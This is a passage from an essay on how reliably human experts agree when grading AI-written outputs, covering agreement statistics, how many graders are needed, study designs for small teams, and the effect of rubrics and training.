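The question with the highest raw agreement has the lowest kappa. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is 0.82 for correctness and 0.86 for evidence, and call both values "almost perfect". But the scientists considered most of the criticisms correct and well supported, so they would have agreed on most of them in any case. In *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, two annotators agreed on only 78.3% of the pairs they compared. Their kappa was nevertheless 0.66, because chance agreement was about 37%. (They compared just 23 pairs, so both figures are rough.)

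For an organisation that wants to discard bad critiques, it matters most whether two graders agree on which ones are wrong. Kim and colleagues' figures allow a reconstruction, because a criticism has two ratings for significance only if both scientists had called it correct:

| | Criticisms by human reviewers | Criticisms by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both scientists call it correct | 470 | 273 |
| Only one does | 87 | 42 |
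| Neither does | 11 | 25 |
| Raw agreement | 84.7% | 87.6% |
| Agreement on "not correct" | 20% | 54% |

Raw agreement is nearly the same for AI and human criticisms. But when one scientist rejected an AI criticism, the other also rejected it about half the time, compared with a fifth of the time for a human reviewer's criticism. If the scientists had rejected criticisms at random at the same rates, these figures would have been 14% for AI criticisms and 10% for human ones.

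The format may explain part of this difference. Each AI criticism came with a stated claim and quotations from the paper, which makes a mistake easier to find, while a human criticism was usually a paragraph of free text. The scientists could also see which criticisms came from AI, so a shared distrust of AI might have led them to reject the same ones. The instructions told them to choose "not correct" if they had any slight doubt, so their answers depended heavily on what each person considered a slight doubt. They had no training session to compare their standards.

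The 59.9% agreement on significance is inflated because it leaves out every criticism whose correctness was in dispute. If "not correct" is counted as a fourth verdict, the two scientists agreed on about 481 of the 908 criticisms, or 53%.

### Finished work: preferences and pass marks

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark consists of tasks from 44 occupations, each based on real work by an experienced professional. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had people from the relevant occupation rank unlabelled pieces of work, some by AI models and some by a human expert. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The graders agreed 71% of the time. If ties were rare, this is a kappa of about 0.42.

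The graders considered structure, style and formatting as well as accuracy, so their scores could depend a lot on taste. They may also have recognised some of the models. Claude often wrote in the first person, for example, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. If graders share an opinion of a model they recognise, they will agree more than they would on anonymous work.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI agents on freelance projects such as animation, product design and data analysis. Graders see the client's brief and the work a human freelancer delivered, and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that graders agreed on 94.4% of these pass-or-fail decisions.

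This percentage is the highest in this section but one of the least informative, because the best agent at the time passed only 2.5% of the projects. If two graders each passed 3% of the work at random, they would agree 94% of the time. The high agreement shows that graders failed nearly everything, but not that they would pass the same few projects. When graders compared the work of two AI agents, with three possible verdicts, they agreed only 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. They directly contradicted each other in 5.9% of the comparisons, so most disagreements, as in the Allen Institute's study, were about whether there was a difference worth mentioning.

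Agents have since become much better. If an agent passed 40% of the projects, graders would agree by chance only 52% of the time, so the same pass-or-fail question would be a real test of the graders.

Investment research is closer to the work of a research organisation, but grading it takes a lot of expert time. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) had eight domain experts grade 32 AI-written reports on listed companies. The experts rated comprehensiveness, coherence, the quality of the assumptions and analytical depth, each on a four-level scale from poor to excellent. Haque and colleagues expected this scale to produce more consistent grades than a ten-point one. At least two experts graded each report, but the published agreement rates compare the experts with AI judges, so they don't show how often two experts agreed. Grading one report took an expert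 tens of hours. At 20 hours per grade, grading all 32 reports twice would take 1,280 hours, which helps to explain why such data are scarce.

### Scores on a scale

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science. The papers are written by people, so differences between the scores reflect disagreement among experts rather than anything specific to AI output. But the evaluators rate how much a paper matters as well as whether it is sound, which few studies of AI output do. On each of seven criteria, they give the paper a percentile from 0 to 100, comparing it with all the serious research in the same area that they have seen in the last three years.

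*Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that different evaluators gave the same papers. It used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores put the papers in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Criterion | Rank correlation between evaluators |
|---|---|
| Overall assessment | 0.43 |
| Claims and evidence | 0.40 |
| Methods | 0.36 |
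| Logic and communication | 0.23 |
| Advancing knowledge and practice | 0.18 |
| Relevance to global priorities | 0.13 |
| Open and collaborative science | −0.03 |

Two evaluators' overall scores differed by 11 points on average and by 30 to 40 points for some papers. Evaluators also gave a 90% confidence range for each score, which often spanned 20 to 40 points. A typical gap between two evaluators was therefore well within the uncertainty each reported.

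The low correlation for relevance may partly reflect how The Unjournal selects papers. It chooses papers it expects to be important, so most irrelevant ones never reach an evaluator, and the rest are hard to rank. The correlations are also imprecise because the sample is small. For the overall assessment, which rests on 37 papers, the 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 0.66.

Large disagreements about human work are not unusual. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in which two committees independently reviewed the same submissions. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

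Training and a detailed rubric do not remove the disagreement either. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five AI models explain in one sentence what a speaker meant at one point in an interview with a mathematics teacher. For example, when an interviewer said "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", one model wrote that the interviewer was astonished, and the raters scored this very highly. Four trained raters divided up 60 such sentences so that three of them scored each one from 1 to 5. The ICC for a single rater was 0.55 for accuracy and 0.49 for both nuance and coherence. For the average of three raters, it was 0.74 to 0.78.

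These values are approximate, because Han and colleagues used the consistency form of the ICC although their raters rotated.

### When ten raters are not enough

For *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues, 2025), ten linguists who were native speakers of Kanuri, a language of West and Central Africa, rated the same 400 AI-written sentences. Four models had written 100 sentences each, and the linguists scored them from 1 to 7 for how readable and natural they were.

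Five or six linguists were enough for an ICC above 0.5 on Claude's sentences, but the ICC stayed below 0.5 on the two GPT models' sentences even with all ten. Three linguists rated GPT-4o the best of the four models, two of them with averages of 6.6 or more. The other seven rated it the worst, with averages of 1.4 or less. GPT-4o's overall average was about 2.6, far from the averages that at least nine of the ten linguists gave it.

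The lead reviewer later explained that GPT-4o had written good Hausa, a different language of the region. The instructions asked about Kanuri, so the high scores were mistakes. The linguists probably differed in how they understood the task rather than in how they judged individual sentences. Those who accepted Hausa would score nearly every sentence high, and the others would score nearly every sentence low. An average of all the scores would not represent either group, but looking at each linguist's scores separately would have revealed the problem.

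Kanuri was an extreme case, but not the only one. DeRenzi and colleagues had more than one linguist for nine of their ten main languages. In four of the nine, the readability scores depended more on which linguist was rating than on which model had written the sentence.

### Similar outputs produce more disagreement

The clearest evidence of what changes agreement comes from *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, because the researchers could vary the systems while keeping the graders and instructions the same. They recalculated agreement for a few systems at a time:

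| Systems compared | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|
| The two best | 55.3% |
| The three best | 57.0% |
| All six | 55.0% |
| One strong, one middling and one weak | 64.1% |
| One strong and one weak | 73.1% |

The same experts thus look much more reliable when one report is plainly worse. Part of the difference comes from how the researchers decided which systems were strong and weak. They used the experts' own rankings, so systems that the experts agreed about were more likely to end up far apart. The samples are also small. If the researchers drew the systems evenly, each pair was compared about 40 times, and the 73.1% could easily be off by 14 points.

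An organisation choosing between two leading models should therefore expect its analysts to disagree often, even if they are careful. This may matter little if the outputs are nearly equal in quality, since either choice is acceptable and the organisation can decide on price or speed. Frequent disagreement is more worrying when a wrong choice has serious consequences, for example if one of two similar reports contains a dangerous error that only some of the analysts notice.

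### Facts and importance

In Kim and colleagues' study, scientists agreed about as much on significance as on correctness after correcting for chance, with a kappa of 0.31 for significance and 0.28 for correctness. Raw agreement was higher for correctness, at 85.8% compared with 59.9%, but more of it was expected by chance because the scientists had only two options for correctness, one of them rare, and three for significance. Kim and colleagues call significance the most subjective of their three questions, which fits the raw agreement but not the kappa values.

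For AI criticisms alone, kappa was 0.47 for correctness and 0.22 for significance. For human criticisms it was 0.12 and 0.34, but so few of those were wrong that the value for correctness is hard to interpret. In this study, then, graders of AI output agreed more on correctness than on significance, as expected. This suggests that a second grader adds more to judgements of significance than to judgements of correctness.

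The Unjournal's scores mostly fit this pattern too, with higher correlations for evidence and methods than for relevance. Open science is an exception. Whether a paper shares its data and code is largely a matter of fact, but the evaluators' scores on this criterion were unrelated. They may have differed on how much openness to expect from an unfinished working paper. Graders can disagree even about a criterion based on facts anyone could check if nobody has said how many points those facts are worth.

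### One overall score or several separate ones

In two more rounds, the Allen Institute's experts scored each report on separate criteria before ranking it. They flagged irrelevant passages, judged whether the report covered what they expected, and checked whether the cited sources supported its claims. Grading three reports this way took about 90 minutes, twice as long as before.

The researchers then compared each expert's ranking with the same expert's scores. One expert's preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another cared more about relevance and whether claims had support. Two people can therefore give the same scores on every criterion and still prefer different reports. Suppose both give report A 9 points for relevance and 5 for its citations, and report B 6 and 9. An expert who counts relevance double gets a weighted average of 7.7 for A and 7.0 for B, while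 one who counts citations double gets 6.3 and 8.0. More careful reading wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because the two experts differ only in how they weight the criteria.

Separate scores for each criterion can show where graders disagree, but they don't necessarily reduce the disagreement. At The Unjournal, evaluators agreed more on the overall assessment than on any single criterion. An overall score may vary less because it combines several impressions, so an unusual opinion about one aspect has less influence.

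Mazeika and colleagues found in early trials that detailed checklists were often inadequate, especially for design, because work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. They switched to a single overall judgement with a written justification.

### What expertise changes

Experience alone does not produce agreement. The people who wrote GDPval's tasks had worked in their occupations for an average of 14 years, and graders from those occupations still disagreed on more than a quarter of the comparisons. The Unjournal's evaluators and the Kanuri linguists were also experts.

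*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* compares two levels of expertise. In the first of two rounds with separate criteria, four experts chose 20 existing questions in or near their own field. In the second, all five experts each wrote five new questions on subjects they knew intimately. Only one expert graded each question, so the results show how closely experts agreed with an AI judge, not with each other. The judge's verdicts matched the experts' overall preferences in 65.0% of comparisons in the first round and 57.3% in the second.

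The paper takes this as a sign that deep experts have standards which a model can't yet reproduce. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. With 60 comparisons in the first round and 75 in the second, a gap of 7.7 points could easily be chance. The second round also had different questions, a fifth expert, and a replacement for one of the AI systems.

In a smaller follow-up, the experts reviewed 151 cases in which they had disagreed with the AI judge about whether part of a report was relevant. They saw the AI's reasoning where it was available, and could keep their answer, switch to the AI's, or call the difference subjective. They kept their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time. Experts who had chosen a question near their field switched more often, while those who had written the question more often said that both answers were defensible.

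Some of the experts may have deferred to the AI, since nobody argued for their original answer. Even so, recorded disagreements often seem weaker than they look, and the experts would not have insisted on many of their first answers. The result also suggests a difference between knowing a field and having a purpose. Someone who wrote the question knows what they wanted from the answer, and another person's argument that a passage is relevant can't settle whether it was relevant to the person who asked.

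### No figures for a single working team

None of these studies had members of one team rate how useful the same outputs were for their own work. Kim and colleagues' question about significance comes closest, but the scientists judged whether a criticism would improve somebody else's paper. The Allen Institute's experts ranked reports by personal preference, but most of the questions were not their own and they had no further use for the answers. *RideWay*'s two annotators worked for the same organisation, but annotation was part of their job and they were not choosing a tool for themselves.

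Shared background knowledge should bring colleagues' scores closer together, while different projects should push them apart. It is therefore hard to say whether a team's figure would be higher or lower than the 55% from computer science reports or the 60% from peer review, and applying either one to a particular team would be a guess.

An organisation can easily measure how often its own analysts agree. If two of them independently grade 100 critiques, about as many as GiveWell's reviewers read in the whole pilot, their agreement rate will usually be within about 10 percentage points of their long-run rate. Another pair from the same team could have a different rate.

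## How many analysts are enough

Suppose two analysts give the same AI report 8 and 5 out of 10, and both stand by their scores. The average of 6.5 may be nobody's opinion, but it is usually a better guess at what the whole team would say than either score alone. The argument for averaging has three premises:

1. Every score contains some error that comes from the grader, such as severity, a bad day or an unusual interest in the topic.
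2. The errors of different graders are at least partly independent.
3. Averaging shrinks the independent part, because one grader's high score tends to offset another's low one.

Error here means any difference between a score and what the organisation wants to measure. If it wants the team's average opinion, the effect of one analyst's unusual needs on a score counts as error, even though the score is right for that analyst.

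Averaging several graders' scores divides a single grader's error variance by the number of graders if their errors are fully independent, which is the assumption most likely to fail. With independent errors, four graders cut the variance to a quarter and the typical error to half.

### What each extra grader adds

In 1910 the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown separately published a formula for how reliability grows with the number of measurements. For graders it reads:

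reliability of the average = k × R / (1 + (k − 1) × R)

Here k is the number of graders and R is the reliability of one grader's scores, for example the ICC for a single grader.

| Reliability of one grader | Average of 3 | Average of 5 | Average of 8 | Graders needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 16 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 6 |
| 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 3 |

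The gains shrink quickly. If one grader has a reliability of 0.40, the second adds 0.17, the third 0.10 and the eighth only 0.02.

A common target is a reliability of 0.80, which means that if a second panel of the same size, from the same pool of people, graded the same outputs, the two panels' averages would correlate at about 0.80. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025), a guide to collecting ratings of words, gives about 0.8 or 0.9 as the level that researchers generally consider reliable. An organisation that only wants to decide which reports to read first can accept a lower reliability.

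### When graders make the same mistakes

If graders' errors are correlated, a panel is worth fewer independent graders than it has members:

effective number of graders = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the errors of n graders have an average pairwise correlation of r, they count as n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent graders. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits this formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling. Nine graders whose errors correlate at 0.5 count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 graders, and adding more graders can never raise the effective number above 1/r, which is 2 here. If the errors correlate at only 0.1, the nine graders count as five.

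This formula looks much like Spearman and Brown's, but a high correlation has the opposite meaning. Spearman and Brown's R is the correlation between analysts' *scores*, which is good if it comes from real differences between the outputs, while Kish's r is the correlation between their *errors*. An organisation can't tell from the scores alone which kind of correlation it has.

For example, suppose that half of the variance in each grader's scores comes from the real quality of the reports, a quarter from an error that all the graders share, and a quarter from errors of their own. The shared error might be that long reference lists impress them. The ICC for one grader is 0.75, because it counts the shared error as agreement, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.96 for the average of nine graders. But quality accounts for only 64% of the variance in that average, compared with 50% for a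 single grader, and adding more graders can't raise it above 67%.

People who have never met can make correlated errors because some items mislead almost everyone. Kohli estimated that, on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent graders. This implies that their errors correlated at about 0.08 to 0.16. Errors would probably correlate more among colleagues with the same training and manager. A panel can still be useful when its effective number is low. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 AI judges checking product data was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes but did better than any individual judge.

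The correlation between graders' errors also depends on the question they are answering. If an invented citation fools the whole team, the graders all make the same error about whether the report is correct, but their scores still reflect what the team thinks of it. Adding graders from the same team is therefore a good way to measure the team's opinion but a poor way to check facts.

### A test with intelligence reports

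The closest test of the averaging argument used analytical reports written by people, not AI. After the attacks of September 11 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons, the US Congress required intelligence agencies to adopt standards for good analysis. A government office turned these standards into a detailed rubric that describes what earns each grade and what to watch for. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested whether different people using the rubric reach the same conclusions about a report.

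Fifteen raters scored 64 reports on four invented intelligence problems, using eight of the rubric's nine criteria. The raters were all graduates or doctoral students in the arts and humanities with experience of marking essays. They first spent two hours practising on sample reports, comparing their scores in groups of three and agreeing on how to interpret the criteria. They then worked under supervision for four days, each scoring the reports in a different random order, and did not discuss them.

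The table compares the ICCs that Marcoci and colleagues reported with what the Spearman–Brown formula predicts from the value for one rater, which is 0.366 before rounding:

| Raters | Reported ICC | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | – |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

So even with a long rubric, training and practice, one rater's total score was a poor guide to what the others would say. Marcoci and colleagues advise using at least three raters. To reach 0.80, the formula can be solved for k:

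k = 0.80 × (1 − 0.366) / (0.366 × (1 − 0.80)) = 6.9

That requires seven raters. The 95% interval for the single-rater ICC runs from 0.27 to 0.50, so the number needed could range from five to eleven.

The close match in the table is weaker evidence for the Spearman–Brown formula than it seems, because the match for all fifteen raters was certain in advance. The ICC for one rater and the ICC for an average are calculated from the same variances, and the formula links them exactly. The small groups probably fall short of its predictions because Marcoci and colleagues averaged the results of many possible groups, and groups with poor agreement lower that average more than groups with good agreement raise it. A real test would check whether the average scores of one group of three predict those of another.

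The results for small groups also varied a lot depending on which raters were in them. The 95% interval for pairs drawn from the fifteen raters ran from 0.20 to 0.80, so an organisation that asks two analysts doesn't know whether its pair is near the top or the bottom of that range.

Dropping one criterion from the rubric raised the ICC for three raters from 0.61 to 0.76, about the same as for six raters with the full rubric. The criterion was whether the report "incorporates effective visual information where appropriate". Raters agreed very little on it, and it had almost no connection to the rest of the score. Without it, by the formula, four raters would be enough for an ICC of 0.80 instead of seven. Marcoci and colleagues chose which criterion to drop by looking at the same scores, so the gain might be smaller on new reports. Dropping a criterion also makes sense only if it doesn't matter.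 If the readers need good charts, the organisation should define a good chart more clearly instead.

When the formula gives a very large number of raters, that can be a sign that something is wrong. In Han and colleagues' study of AI interpretations of interviews, the ICC for a single trained rater was 0.55 on accuracy, so four raters would be enough to reach 0.80. For the mental-health experts' criterion on boundaries and disclaimers, the ICC was 0.087, and reaching 0.80 would take 42 experts. It would be better to find out why three experts read that criterion so differently than to hire 42.

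Seven graders may be too few or too many for judging usefulness. Marcoci and colleagues' raters judged the quality of reasoning, which depends less on the reader's own work than usefulness does, so usefulness may need more graders. But analysts may know their subject better than these raters knew intelligence work, so fewer may be enough.

### More outputs or more graders for each?

An organisation with a budget for 100 gradings could grade 100 outputs once each or 10 outputs ten times each. Google Research compares this choice to reviewing a restaurant. A thousand people could each try one meal, which gives a broad impression, or 20 people could each try the same 50 meals, which shows much more about each dish.

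Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied this trade-off with a simulation based on real labels for things like toxic comments and unsafe chatbot conversations. It works as follows:

1. Each item gets its own mix of opinions. For one comment, 70% of people might say "toxic" and 30% "not toxic".
2. The simulator draws a number of human labels from this mix.
3. Model A's labels come from the same mix, so it imitates people perfectly. Model B's come from the mix with some random noise added, so it is worse.
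4. A significance test checks whether the labels show that A is better.

Pandita and colleagues repeated this for budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings, with between 1 and 500 ratings per item. The table shows the smallest budget that was enough to detect the difference when the noise made up 30% of model B's mix, and the number of ratings per item that worked best at that budget. "Majority vote" is how often the model's most common label matches people's. "Full split" compares the percentages for each label, so 70–30 and 55–45 count as different.

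| Labels | Majority vote: budget | Majority vote: per item | Full split: budget | Full split: per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Unsafe chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive texts, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

Measuring the full range of opinion often takes more than ten ratings per item, because a handful is too few to distinguish a 70–30 split from a 55–45 one. If the ratings will be reduced to a majority vote, which discards the split, it's usually better to spend the money on more items. One exception was a question about tweets with 12 possible labels. The majority vote worked best there with 100 ratings per item, perhaps because a few ratings spread over so many labels rarely produce a clear winner.

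*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) similarly found that, for numerical ratings, even five to ten per item were not enough for many common measures.

Both studies treat an item's ratings as an anonymous sample, although the same person rates many items and brings the same habits to all of them. A follow-up by Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, instead drew whole raters, with all their labels, from datasets that record who rated what. The required budgets went up. For the toxic comments, where the same few people had labelled batches of 20, the majority-vote measure needed 2,500 ratings instead of 500. For the chatbot conversations, which 123 people had all rated, one measure of the full split still needed only 1,000 ratings, but the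 best number per item rose from 40 to 100. Even the majority vote did best with 40 ratings per item on these data, so the advice to prefer more items for majority votes isn't a general rule.

### Do these results apply to a team of five?

A five-person research team can't follow the advice to get more than ten ratings per output. It would also struggle to produce 1,000 ratings, which Google Research calls a modest budget. That many ratings would take about 67 hours of work at four minutes per critique, as in GiveWell's pilot, or 267 hours at 16 minutes per report, roughly the pace of the Allen Institute's experts.

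Fortunately, the team's problem differs from the one in the simulations, where people label texts and a model does well if its labels match theirs. The team's analysts grade the AI output itself, usually to find out which tool has the higher average score. They also don't have to represent the population of 21 countries. If the organisation wants to know what its five analysts think and all five answer, there are no missing opinions to estimate.

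In a small team, the average score from some of the analysts tends to be closer to the whole team's average than the usual formulas imply, because those formulas assume a very large pool. If k members of a team of eight grade an output, the variance of their average around the team's average is 1/k × (8 − k)/7 of one analyst's variance. With five members, that is about 9%, compared with 20% for a very large pool. This reduction applies to lasting differences between analysts, but not to inconsistency from day to day.

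Two studies of how people grade AI systems are closer to the team's situation, and both favour grading more items over grading each item more than once. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) used nearly 140,000 ratings that professional translators gave to machine translations. They measured how often a repeated study would preserve every significant difference between the translation systems. With the same total number of ratings, rating each translation once was consistently better than rating half as many documents twice. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, found the same for summaries of news articles. On one seven-point scale, their annotators agreed poorly on individual summaries, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.22. But when they split the data into halves with no annotators or articles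 in common, the five systems' average scores in the two halves correlated at 0.96. Analysts can therefore disagree about most individual outputs and still rank the tools dependably.

That doesn't mean one person should do all the grading. Suppose analysts compare two tools by grading both tools' reports on the same task and subtracting one score from the other. The variance of this gap might be 1.0 from differences between tasks, 0.5 from analysts who favour different tools, and 1.5 from everything else. With time for 60 such comparisons, the variance of the average gap would be:

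| Design | From tasks | From analysts | From the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tasks, all five analysts on each | 0.083 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.208 |
| 60 tasks, one of five analysts on each | 0.017 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.142 |
| 60 tasks, one analyst for all of them | 0.017 | 0.500 | 0.025 | 0.542 |

The numbers are invented for illustration. Adding tasks reduces the first part and adding analysts reduces the second, whether or not the analysts grade the same tasks. A single analyst is by far the worst choice, however many tasks that analyst grades. Standard sample-size calculations don't help here because they treat only the participants as a source of random variation, as *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* explains.

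If the organisation wants to judge individual outputs, for example to decide which of 15 critiques to investigate, it needs several graders for each one. The other critiques don't help it decide whether a particular one is worth a week of work.

### Who should grade which tool?

A team with three analysts and three tools can have every analyst grade every tool (a shared design) or give each analyst one tool (a split design). The split design is appealing because each analyst has to learn only one tool. Suppose the team's average scores would be 7 for tool X, 6 for tool Y and 5 for tool Z. Analyst A scores everything 2 points below the team average, and analyst C scores everything 2 points above it.

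| | Tool X | Tool Y | Tool Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Analyst B | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Analyst C | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Shared design: average of all three | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Split design: A grades X, B grades Y, C grades Z | 5 | 6 | 7 |

In the shared design, A's severity lowers all three tools' scores equally, so it cancels out of the comparison. In the split design, it lowers only tool X's scores, which reverses the ranking. Grading more outputs wouldn't help, because A would still give tool X an average of about 5 after a hundred reports. The team can't correct for severity afterwards either, because it can't tell a severe analyst from a weak tool. If it subtracts each analyst's average from their scores, all three tools end up with an average of zero.

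Less extreme differences in severity also matter. The average ratings of the three mental-health experts differed by up to 0.55 points on a five-point scale. In a split design, two equally good tools could receive scores that far apart just because different experts graded them.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on designing such studies, separates errors that change the ranking from errors that only move all scores up or down. In the shared design, an analyst's severity moves all scores together and so doesn't change the ranking, but a preference for one tool can still change it. If A dislikes long reports and tool X writes long ones, A's dislike has its full effect in the split design and a third of that effect in the shared design.

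However, not every analyst has to grade every task, as long as whoever grades a task grades all the tools' outputs for it. Riley and colleagues compared this arrangement with assigning translations to raters at random. For translations from English to German, it roughly doubled the chance that a repeated study would confirm the results. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), an earlier study of translation, also recommends using the same documents and, where possible, the same raters for all systems. If a team has already assigned outputs at random, it can rescale each analyst's scores to the same average and spread, which helped considerably in Riley and colleagues' data. This works only if each analyst has graded a mixture of tools.

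The shared design can bias usefulness scores in particular. An analyst who has just read tool X's report on malaria vaccines already knows much of what tool Y's report contains, so the second report may seem less useful than it would have alone. Randomizing the order for each task spreads this disadvantage evenly over the tools but doesn't remove it, so all the scores may be somewhat too low.

### A plan for a small team

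Suppose five analysts want to choose between three AI tools. This plan gives each of them 12 tasks, or 36 outputs:

1. **Run a pilot.** All five independently grade the same ten outputs, then look for a criterion that nobody agrees on or an analyst who has misunderstood the scale. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot of this kind to find out where the variation comes from before choosing a design. Ten outputs are too few to calculate how many graders the team needs, since an ICC of 0.37 would have a 95% interval of very roughly 0.05 to 0.7.
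2. **Choose 36 real tasks.** Six are common tasks that all five analysts grade. The other 30 come from the analysts' own work, six from each, and only the analyst who supplied a task grades it.
3. **Run all three tools on every task**, remove the tools' names and shuffle the order. Analysts finish grading before they discuss anything.
4. **Compare the tools within each task.** For each analyst, calculate how far each tool is ahead of the others on average over the 12 tasks. This gives five numbers for each pair of tools.
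5. **Use the common tasks to measure agreement** and to report how many of the five found each output useful.

With the invented variances from the earlier example, the average gap between two tools would have a variance of 0.175. That is slightly higher than with 60 separate tasks but lower than if everybody graded the same 12, and the team would also learn how far its members agree. Grading would take each analyst about two and a half hours for short critiques and nearly ten for long reports, so with long reports the team might drop the weakest tool after the pilot.

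The 180 scores come from only five analysts, so they are not independent. Steen and Markert simulated studies in which all systems were equally good and three people did all the judging. Common significance tests that ignored who had given which score gave false positives in about 40% of these studies, instead of the intended 5%. It is safer to compare the tools using the five numbers from step 4. If two tools were equally good, all five analysts would still lean the same way about one time in 16, and at least four of the five would do so more than a third of the time. A four-to-one result is therefore weak evidence about what other analysts would prefer. If these five are the only people who will use the tool, other analysts' preferences matter less, and the main uncertainty is whether the next tasks will resemble the 36 they graded.

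## Shared rules, discussion and combining the scores

Comparing three AI tools with five analysts takes between 12 and 50 hours of grading. Whoever pays for those hours may object that the analysts disagree only because nobody has told them what "useful" means. On this view, breaking the word down into yes-or-no questions that anyone can answer, and training the graders on examples until they agree, should remove most of the disagreement. One trained grader with a good rubric would then be as good as five.

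### How much a rubric and training help

Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026), in *ReportLogic*, tested this on AI-written research reports. Trained annotators compared pairs of reports and said which one was better, or that they tied. Some comparisons came with no rubric. Others came with a general rubric that defined eight aspects of good reasoning, such as whether the main claims have evidence. In a third version, an AI model had read both reports and turned each aspect into a specific question, with hints about where to look and examples of good and bad answers. The last column follows from the published agreement and kappa:

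| Rubric | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 0.37 | 53% |
| General | 78.7% | 0.67 | 36% |
| Specific to the two reports | 81.7% | 0.71 | 37% |

Kappa nearly doubled, while raw agreement rose by less than 12 points. Much of the rise in kappa came from a fall in chance agreement, which suggests that annotators with a rubric spread their verdicts more evenly over the three options. If chance agreement had stayed at 53%, the general rubric would have raised kappa to 0.55 instead of 0.67, still a considerable improvement. Even with the best rubric, two annotators disagreed on almost one pair in five. The specific rubric may also have led annotators to check the same passages and overlook the same problems elsewhere.

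Adding criteria doesn't always improve agreement. In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had five AI models grade research reports. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.46 when the models gave an overall impression and 0.33 when they scored 101 detailed items. It rose to 0.55 once experts had also listed what a good report on each question should contain. People might respond differently, but the results for both people and models suggest that graders benefit most from guidance about the specific task.

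Training has had smaller effects. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), seven reviewers rated AI responses in mental-health conversations before and after calibration, in which graders compare their scores and align their standards. Six of them moved closer to an expert's reference ratings, by between 0.8 and 7.8 percentage points. The seventh moved further away, and the researchers dropped that reviewer, which can raise a panel's agreement but isn't an effect of training. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts rated conversations for skills such as conflict resolution, and their kappas were only 0.45 to 0.64 after several rounds of calibration.

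### Are yes-or-no questions easier to agree on?

Analysts usually agree more often when a scale has fewer categories, partly because they have fewer distinctions to make. For *EpiQAL* (2026), three doctoral students scored test questions as poor, acceptable or good. They gave exactly the same score 48% to 69% of the time, depending on the set of questions. Merging "acceptable" and "good" raised agreement above 91%, although the students hadn't changed any of their original scores. The merged scale works for removing poor questions but can't identify the best ones.

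A yes-or-no question can be as vague as a scale. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), people graded students' answers on several criteria. Alpha was 0.68 on one yes-or-no criterion and 0.17 on another, about argumentation.

van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026), in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, tried to repair a checklist of this kind. It had 21 yes-or-no questions about how fully a study reports its statistical methods. They followed four rules:

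- replace vague terms with something a reader can observe
- ask one thing at a time
- avoid "if so" follow-up questions
- ask only about things the text should state.

One question was whether a study reported the size of each group for all the statistical models it tested. AI graders tended to say yes if they found the sizes for some models, while the human experts said yes only if the study gave them for all. After van der Kuil and colleagues split the question in two, one about the final model and one about all models, agreement between five AI graders and the human ratings on the same 38 studies rose from 0.41 to 0.60, measured by Fleiss' kappa.

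Some of that increase came from deleting four questions, including one on which the AI models matched the human rating only about 10% of the time. The experiment also reused the old human ratings, fitted to the new questions, so it doesn't show whether two people would agree more. The four rules are still sensible and take little effort to apply.

A rubric can therefore reduce the number of graders an organisation needs, but rarely to one. The intelligence-report study by Marcoci and colleagues still needed seven trained raters to reach a reliability of 0.80.

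### What the checkable version leaves out

Suppose GiveWell replaced "Is this critique useful?" with three questions:

1. Is the point missing from both the report and the team's own list of open questions?
2. Does the critique cite a source that exists and supports it?
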